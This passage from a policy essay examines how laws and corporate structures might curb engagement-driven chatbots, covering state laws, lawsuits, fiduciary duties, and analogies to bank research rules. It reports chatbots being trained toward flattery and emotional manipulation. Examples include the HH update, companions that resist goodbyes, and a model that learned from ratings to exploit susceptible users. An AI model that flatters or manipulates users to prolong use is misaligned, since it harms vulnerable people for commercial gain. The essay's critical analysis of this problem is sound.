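At home, the question is whether ChatGPT is a "mental health chatbot" under Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which sets two conditions. First, the conversation must resemble a confidential talk with a therapist, which this one could. Second, either the company must claim that the chatbot can help people manage or treat mental health conditions, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. OpenAI's disclaimers count against the second condition, but a court could decide that a reasonable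 person would still expect ChatGPT to help someone manage a gambling problem.

If ChatGPT is covered, OpenAI cannot use what the man wrote about his relapse to show him advertisements for betting or loans. OpenAI already promises not to advertise in sensitive conversations, but the law would go further, because it bans using any message to a mental health chatbot to choose advertisements. If the man later asked about cheap hotels, OpenAI could not use that question to choose an advertisement either. Applying the law to ChatGPT would therefore end its topic-based advertising throughout Utah, and a court might hesitate to read the definition so broadly.

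Neither state's law would stop ChatGPT from ending every answer with a question that keeps the man talking. OpenAI would not break either law if he spent as many hours on the chatbot as he used to spend gambling.

### New York's ban on engagement features for minors

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for users under 18. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) adds Article 48 to the state's business law, and it covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation. It exempts customer service bots and research tools only if they cannot discuss anything else, so it covers ChatGPT.

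The law bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features, including flattery or sycophancy, emotional appeals, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, unprompted questions about feelings, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. It also bans answers that "optimize user engagement" in ways that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails.

The rule on engagement is weaker than it appears, because companies write most of their own guardrails. If a company has no guardrail against prolonging a conversation, an answer that prolongs one might not supersede any guardrail. De Freitas and colleagues tested companions' replies to users who said goodbye. A companion that says it exists only for the user would probably break the rules on emotional appeals and relationships, but one that says it has one more thing to tell the user might not, even though that reply kept people in the conversation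 longest.

Some of the other rules could make chatbots less safe. One bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours earlier. This should make it harder to target vulnerable users, but it also appears to forbid OpenAI from using a teenager's earlier mention of suicide in its safety summaries. The ban on unprompted questions about feelings could also discourage useful checks on someone in distress.

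*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's attorney general can issue regulations, which could settle some questions like this.

New York's Article 48 handles age better than California's SB 243. California's extra protections apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, so the company, like a British gambling operator, has a reason not to find out users' ages. In New York, a company may offer the features banned for minors only after it has checked that the user is an adult, and it cannot rely on the user's word.

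The penalties also affect the incentive more directly. The attorney general can ask a court to take away the profits from a violation and to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A company that unlawfully trained a model on teenagers' conversations could lose the model as well as the profits. If each banned answer counts as a separate violation, which the law leaves unclear, 1,000 of them could cost the company $25 million.

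Article 48 does not protect adults once the company has confirmed their age, although many people who describe compulsive chatbot use are adults.

### Other state laws from 2026

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws that year, according to JCOTS. Most proposals required crisis referrals and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, and left enforcement to the attorney general. Some revived an idea missing from SB 243 by limiting unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors. JCOTS recommends that Virginia go further by banning designs that make it harder to leave a chat or delete an account, for users of all ages.

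California added another law in September. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it requires chatbot developers to publish a child safety assessment every year and submit their products to independent audits. Levy adds that the auditors will check whether companies comply.

Giving auditors access to company records could matter more for the conflict of interest than banning more kinds of answers, because outsiders would no longer have to rely on what a company tells them. Common Sense Media's testers had to spend hours posing as teenagers to discover that ChatGPT's break reminders hardly ever appeared. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check how often real teenagers saw the reminders and whether they then stopped.

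### Federal device rules, the FTC and preemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression would normally need the agency's permission, while one that offers general wellness support usually would not. In November 2025 the FDA had not yet authorised any mental health devices that use generative AI, and it asked outside advisers how it should regulate them.

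Device regulation could make companies prove that a treatment works. But whether it applies depends on a product's intended use, so it also rewards companies for claiming less. OpenAI's disclaimer about its health features may be an honest warning to users, but it also helps keep ChatGPT outside these rules.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered companies including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Snap and Character.AI to explain how they test the safety of their chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC also asked how the companies make money from engagement, and their answers could reveal a good deal about the conflict of interest. The inquiry does not place any limits on the companies.

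The federal government has also tried to discourage state laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order cannot override state laws as an act of Congress could. It made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says this led several states to concentrate on minors. The order may therefore have contributed to weaker protection for adults.

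Congress had not passed any chatbot law by the end of July 2026, and in late October Levy still described it as doing little to regulate AI. Three of the bills would have quite different effects:

- The KIDS Act, which the House has passed, would require crisis resources for minors and a break reminder after three hours.
- The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions.
- The SAFE BOTs Act would require break reminders for minors and block states from passing laws on the same matters.

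The SAFE BOTs Act is the clearest threat to New York's approach. If courts decided that Article 48 covered the same matters as the Act, companies could give users a reminder every three hours instead of following Article 48's limits on flattery and emotional appeals. Companies that profit from long conversations would have good reason to prefer the reminder.

### Enforcement under older laws

The largest cases so far rely on laws that predate chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and having it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. Florida filed a similar lawsuit in June, and Pennsylvania's medical board has sued Character.AI over a chatbot that called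 itself a doctor of psychiatry.

These laws apply whether or not ChatGPT counts as a "companion" or "mental health" product. The states will have to prove that OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly, which is harder than showing that a required crisis protocol is missing. But the states are asking courts for changes to how ChatGPT works as well as penalties, so a victory could affect the design choices that prolong use.

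OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The reminders are a weak answer unless they appear more often now than they did in Common Sense Media's tests.

The new state laws may be hard to enforce. JCOTS points out that attorneys general have few staff for the work, and that no technical agency exists to clarify vague terms or oversee audits. Companies may also challenge the laws as limits on free speech, because the First Amendment protects the right to listen as well as the right to speak. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

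Technology and business groups strongly opposed Article 48, according to one of its sponsors, Alex Bores, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The State Assembly still passed it unanimously. Article 48's list of banned answers seems more exposed to a free-speech challenge than Utah's rules on advertising and data, though those are not entirely safe either. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions, ruling that it violated the freedom of speech of drug companies and data sellers.

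## Proposals to separate engagement from care inside AI companies

Most state chatbot laws regulate what a chatbot says but let the company decide who judges its models and by what measures. Some researchers want to change how companies make those decisions by separating the staff who pursue engagement from the staff responsible for users' wellbeing. The philosopher Benjamin Lange makes a detailed case for this in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), arguing that a company whose chatbot people rely on for months owes them the loyalty of a trustee. American regulators imposed a similar separation on investment banks in 2003, and researchers have measured its effects.

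### When a developer becomes a fiduciary

Lange points to three features of long-term chatbot use. The developer keeps making choices that affect users' mental health, time and attention. Users cannot protect themselves against bad choices, because they cannot see the training data or the company's tests. They also come to rely on the developer as they share personal information and build a history with the chatbot.

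These features alone do not make a developer a fiduciary, since an employer has power over its workers' welfare without being their fiduciary. The developer must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest. Lange thinks developers do this by designing chatbots for advice or companionship that show concern for users and invite their trust. He argues that this binds the developer even if its terms of service disclaim the duty.

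The most debatable step in the argument is treating a show of concern as a promise to put users' interests first. Hotel receptionists also show concern for guests, and guests don't take that as a promise to put their interests before the hotel's. The argument is stronger when a company offers wellbeing support.

Lange argues that the strength of the undertaking depends on what the chatbot is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long the company expects people to use it. Companion apps are the clearest case, but he thinks a general assistant also qualifies once someone has used it for months and given it custom instructions and personal details. His account would therefore cover many ChatGPT users. It may not cover models that people run on their own computers.

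A developer that qualifies owes its users four duties.

| Duty | What the developer owes | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting its own interests above the user's | Keeping a flattering model because it brings people back |
| Care | Informed judgment, which includes looking for harm | Never checking whether long use makes some people worse |
| Candour | Telling users the important facts, at the start and later | Changing a companion's personality without notice |
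| Good faith | Using its power only for purposes users could expect | Overriding users' settings to suit its own idea of how they should use AI |

Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for people. The developer expects to lose engagement and announces the change in advance. Even though it acts in good faith, Lange counts the change as a breach if users had not authorised it, unless the law or the protection of minors requires it. A company that wanted to wean people off a flattering chatbot could therefore face a complaint from the people it was trying to help. Lange would require a stronger justification for such changes and, where possible, give users a choice, although those most attached to the old version may be the most likely to keep it.

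### Loyalty and the choice of metrics

Lange sorts the measures a company might use to train its models into three kinds. Signals that track whether users benefited create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to users' interests, so relying on them is at first a failure of competence. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the company knows about the flaw and doesn't fix it because that would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start.

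OpenAI's HH update involved both the last two kinds, in the form of thumbs-up ratings and the rate of daily return. By Lange's standard, OpenAI's account of the episode describes a lapse of care, while its employees' account comes closer to describing disloyalty. But the categories can overlap, as they did in the heart reactions Meta used for training.

Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a conflict of interest creates a risk of bad judgment. Lange is stricter. He thinks a company that makes decisions under such a conflict has already breached its duty, even if it harms nobody. He compares the company to a trustee who breaches her duty by investing the trust's money in a business she profits from, even if the investment does well.

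Fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it, so that it does not shape their judgment, and if that also fails, they must stop the conflicted activity. Lange proposes four ways for an AI company to neutralise the conflict:

- separate teams for engagement metrics and for decisions that affect users, such as how to train and test a model
- independent review of training and testing, with written reasons for any choice that favours engagement over users' interests
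- records of the basis for each decision, which outsiders can check later
- identifiable people who answer for those decisions

The first measure, a separate team, protects users only if the team can stop a release, as the HH update shows. OpenAI already had such a team, Model Behavior, which said that HH felt off, but the company released it anyway. Written reasons for the release would have helped outsiders judge the managers' decision.

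Lange thinks conflicts of interest are harder to neutralise in chatbots than in financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives, so her firm can change how it pays her. In a commercial chatbot, the engagement metric is closely tied to what training rewards, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. For example, the chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned from ratings alone to exploit susceptible users, so a wall between teams would have had no manager's instruction to block.

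Lange's four measures therefore depend on engineering progress, and where they fail, the company must stop the conflicted activity. At its narrowest, this rule means that a company must stop using retention or revenue to shape training. That seems feasible, since Meta chose how much weight to give hearts and could have chosen zero. The company would still want users to renew their subscriptions, so the conflict would still affect its managers' decisions, which are the easiest to protect with separate teams and written reasons.

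### Objections to information fiduciaries

Lange's account follows an earlier proposal by Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, to treat companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries". The companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do to their patients and clients. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes support for the idea among both Democrats and Republicans. *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies* (Open Markets Institute) notes that Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse it, which might have worried its supporters.

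The best-known critics, the legal scholars Khan and Pozen, argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the proposal would solve only a small fraction of the problems with online platforms. Even that, they say, would require undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, undermining basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. They also fear that the proposal invites "an enervating complacency" about the platforms' power and leads people to give up on stronger regulation.

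Lange replies that his version is narrower, covering only long-term use of AI assistants and not other digital platforms, and he means it to complement regulation. This addresses the complaint that the idea is oversold as a fix, but the other objections are harder to answer.

Narrowing the duty's scope does not reconcile users' interests with shareholders', because directors face the same conflict over one chatbot as over a whole platform. In *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, Piety also finds supporters of the idea vague about this conflict. A legislature could resolve it by writing the duty into law, since directors must obey laws even when doing so costs shareholders money. But Lange's measures are standards for how companies should organise themselves, and he does not present them as a regulatory scheme. A company that adopts them voluntarily can drop them when its owners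 object.

The objection about fiduciary principles has force because a business that makes money from its users' attention would find it hard to be loyal to them. A duty weak enough for such a business to meet would hardly be fiduciary. Lange avoids this problem by accepting that some profitable activities must stop. This makes his account more consistent, but companies are less likely to adopt it willingly.

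He also warns that developers may claim to comply by taking measures that leave the conflict of interest in place. For example, a company could appoint a review panel with no power to block anything, as OpenAI did with its Expert Council, and call itself loyal to its users. Preventing this would require someone outside the company with the power to punish it.

### The separation of analysts from bankers

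Large investment banks had a similar conflict of interest during the dot-com boom. Their analysts told investors which shares to buy, while their bankers sought fees from the companies that issued those shares. William Donaldson, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2003) that many banks paid analysts largely according to how much profit the bankers made. The SEC alleged that one analyst, Jack Grubman, published a "buy" rating on a company the same day he told colleagues it deserved an "underperform" and called it a "pig".

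Ten firms settled with the regulators in 2003, and two more joined in 2004. The first ten agreed to pay $875 million in penalties and repayments, plus $432.5 million for independent research. They also had to reorganise, and most of the rules for doing so have a plausible equivalent at an AI company.

| Rule for the banks | Possible equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Separate premises, managers, budgets and compliance staff for research | A wellbeing team with its own budget and managers |
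| No link between analysts' pay and banking business, and no evaluation of analysts by bankers | No growth bonuses for the people who test models for harm |
| No analysts in sales pitches to banking clients | No role in marketing for the clinicians who assess a model |
| Publication of each analyst's ratings and forecasts every quarter | Regular publication of results on users' wellbeing |
| A review by an independent monitor after 18 months | A review by an outside auditor |
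| Free independent research for customers, chosen by an outside consultant | Outside help that the company pays for but does not choose |

*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises a study by Larocque and two colleagues of analysts' share recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They compared each analyst's rating of a share with the median rating from all analysts who covered it. Before the settlement, analysts were too favourable to companies that did business with their bank. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. The bias that remained at first came from analysts who had worked at the banks before the settlement, while those hired later showed none.

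At large banks outside the settlement, analysts stayed strongly biased, even though new industry-wide rules applied to them too. The researchers conclude that the 12 banks changed because they expected biased research to cost them more. The study cannot separate the effect of the walls from the effects of the fines and publicity, because the same banks were subject to all three. It suggests that a rule may achieve little at AI companies unless they expect to be penalized for breaking it.

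A later change in the law shows that separating pay is not enough. The JOBS Act let certain analysts participate more in initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public, but kept the restrictions on how banks pay those analysts. *The consequences to analyst involvement in the IPO process* reports that their first recommendations became more optimistic and less accurate. Investors who bought shares after these recommendations lost over 3% by the company's next earnings release. An AI company that ended its clinicians' growth bonuses but had them work with the growth team might get a similar result.

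Strict walls also have drawbacks. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) lists the banks' complaints, including that a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call. A total ban on contact would do more damage at an AI company, because engineers need to know what the clinicians have found. The settlement allowed the contact that analysts needed to act as gatekeepers. An AI company could similarly let the wellbeing team tell engineers to fix or block a model, while barring the growth team from lobbying for a favourable verdict.

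The required separation between analysts and bankers is now looser than it was under the settlement. On 5 December 2025 the SEC consented to end the settlement's remaining requirements (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. Banks must still follow Rule 2241 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defends the change by pointing out that the rule covers more than 250 other firms and still forbids bankers to review draft research or influence analysts' pay. Unlike the settlement, the rule does not require a chaperone for every conversation between bankers and analysts, a safeguard that the former SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had wanted to keep.

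Cook also notes that in 2014 analysts at several of the settlement's banks broke FINRA's rules while competing for a share offering, despite the settlement's stricter separation rules. Larocque's study cannot show whether Rule 2241 works as well as the settlement did, because its data end six years before FINRA adopted the rule.

### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

Telling users about the conflict would be much cheaper for an AI company than reorganising, but experiments suggest that it could make matters worse. In a study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people called estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers with better information about the jar gave each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too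 high. Some advisers in the second group had to disclose this incentive in writing.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed their conflict, and that estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers therefore earned more with disclosure, at the estimators' expense. To take invented figures, suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser who doesn't disclose the conflict suggests $23, and the estimator guesses $22. An adviser who discloses it suggests $27, and the estimator, now more sceptical, takes off $3 and guesses $24, which is further from the true value. An experiment with house prices had much the same result.

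The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and that they may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In a follow-up study, people did judge biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two dice to roll for prizes, and some advisers stood to gain if the other person chose the worse one. Among people who received bad advice, 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed this interest, compared with 52% when the adviser did not. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it because a refusal could look like an accusation. They were less likely to follow bad advice if they could decide in private, had time to think, or heard the disclosure from someone other than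 the adviser.

Some later experiments found that disclosure helps, for instance when people can punish a bad adviser. Cain and Banker, in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. They argue that in real life most bias is unintentional and hard to prove. That seems true of chatbots, since a user can rarely tell whether a warm answer is kind or commercially useful.

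A better argument for disclosure is that it may do more good by changing what the company does than by warning users. Nearly all the earlier studies tested conflicts that advisers could not avoid, according to Carnegie Mellon University. *Nothing to Declare*, by Sah and Loewenstein, found that when advisers can avoid conflicts, having to disclose them leads them to do so. An AI company can avoid some of its conflicts, for example by not training on retention, and it might do so if it otherwise had to disclose them.

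None of these experiments involved chatbots. A chatbot has no guilt that disclosure could relieve, although its designers do. Users could still feel pressure to comply, because many people who stayed after a companion's manipulative goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment did so out of politeness. A notice from a regulator would probably be safer than having the companion tell users that it earns money when they stay. Lange doubts that a warning at sign-up would help with flattery, because users forget it or assume that the current conversation is an exception.

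### Support data, growth targets and referral

Two limited forms of data separation already exist. OpenAI keeps connected medical records out of its main training and its advertising, and Utah restricts what companies can do with messages to mental health chatbots. Fuller separation would keep all data from support conversations away from product and advertising teams.

The main drawback of separation is that only the company sees the early signs of harm. A doctor may meet someone only after a breakdown, while the company has months of conversations that lead up to it. Lange points out that a user who reads one exchange at a time can hardly notice a slow drift, but it shows up in the company's data on many users. He therefore considers failing to look for it a breach of the duty of care, and he would not let a company choose a private design to avoid finding out. A company can keep care separate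 and still monitor for harm if a wellbeing team can study the data and the growth team cannot. But Lange concedes that closer monitoring also gives the company more power over its users.

A company could also extend Lange's rule about metrics to staff targets by leaving support conversations out of its growth figures. Anderson and colleagues observe that retention targets reward continued interaction even when a person would be better off with less. Suppose a lonely man talks to ChatGPT every night about his divorce and then asks it for a recipe. If OpenAI excluded only the conversations about his divorce, the recipe request would still make him a daily active user. OpenAI would have to exclude him from the count altogether for the target to stop rewarding his return.

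Staff with a growth target would then have a reason to classify fewer conversations as support, much as a gambling operator can lower its reported revenue from high-risk players by moving the threshold for high risk. The growth team would also stop noticing if a new feature brought distressed people back more often, so someone else would have to track that. The man's ratings could still shape the model unless the company also removed them from training.

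Referral goes further because someone outside the company provides the care. New York and California already require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. A company could also refer people who cannot cut back to clinicians or to a fellowship such as Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous. The company would still have to recognise who needed help, because an outside service cannot see the warning signs in someone's chats.

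The main problem with referral is that some people have nowhere else to go. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025. A chatbot that offered a phone number and then refused to discuss the problem would leave some people without support for about seven weeks. Funding is another problem, because a clinic that depended on an AI company's donations would be in the same position as GambleAware was. The bank settlement addressed this by having the banks pay for the independent research while an outside consultant had the final say over what to buy.

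### Outside audits and a levy

Lange wants reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer to check how the developer looks for harm. They would have access to its training data, monitoring systems and estimates of what monitoring costs, and could publish their findings. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) calls for a regulator modelled on the one for medicines, with safety tests before release and public reports of harm afterwards. California already provides for outside audits, as does Meta's settlement with the states, but mainly to protect children.

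An audit of wellbeing would need to follow people over time. Vecchione and colleagues criticise existing safety checks for concentrating on single answers and moments of crisis. Such checks would miss someone who becomes a little more dependent each week. An auditor could compare the wellbeing of randomly chosen groups who used different versions of a chatbot for several months.

The main drawback of audits is the loss of privacy, because auditors might have to read very personal conversations, although they could do much of the work with anonymous totals. Auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues note that firms still hire and fire the accountants who audit them, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the company.

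A levy would pay for help and research that the industry does not control. In 2019 a cross-party group of British parliamentarians proposed a levy of 0.5% of profits on social media companies. Britain's compulsory gambling levy has since raised a substantial sum while hardly changing what companies gain from their heaviest customers.

The same would be true of chatbots. In the example of the advertising-funded company, each heavy user brings in $45 a month and costs $27 to serve. A levy at the gambling industry's top rate of 1.1% would take about 50 cents of the $18 profit. To change the incentive, the government would have to charge for heavy use itself. A charge of 0.2 cents on every message after the hundredth in a day would wipe out the profit on those messages and cut the company's monthly profit from each heavy user to $6. But it would also penalise the company for serving a programmer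 who happily sends 300 messages a day, and the company could try to hold people's attention with longer replies instead.
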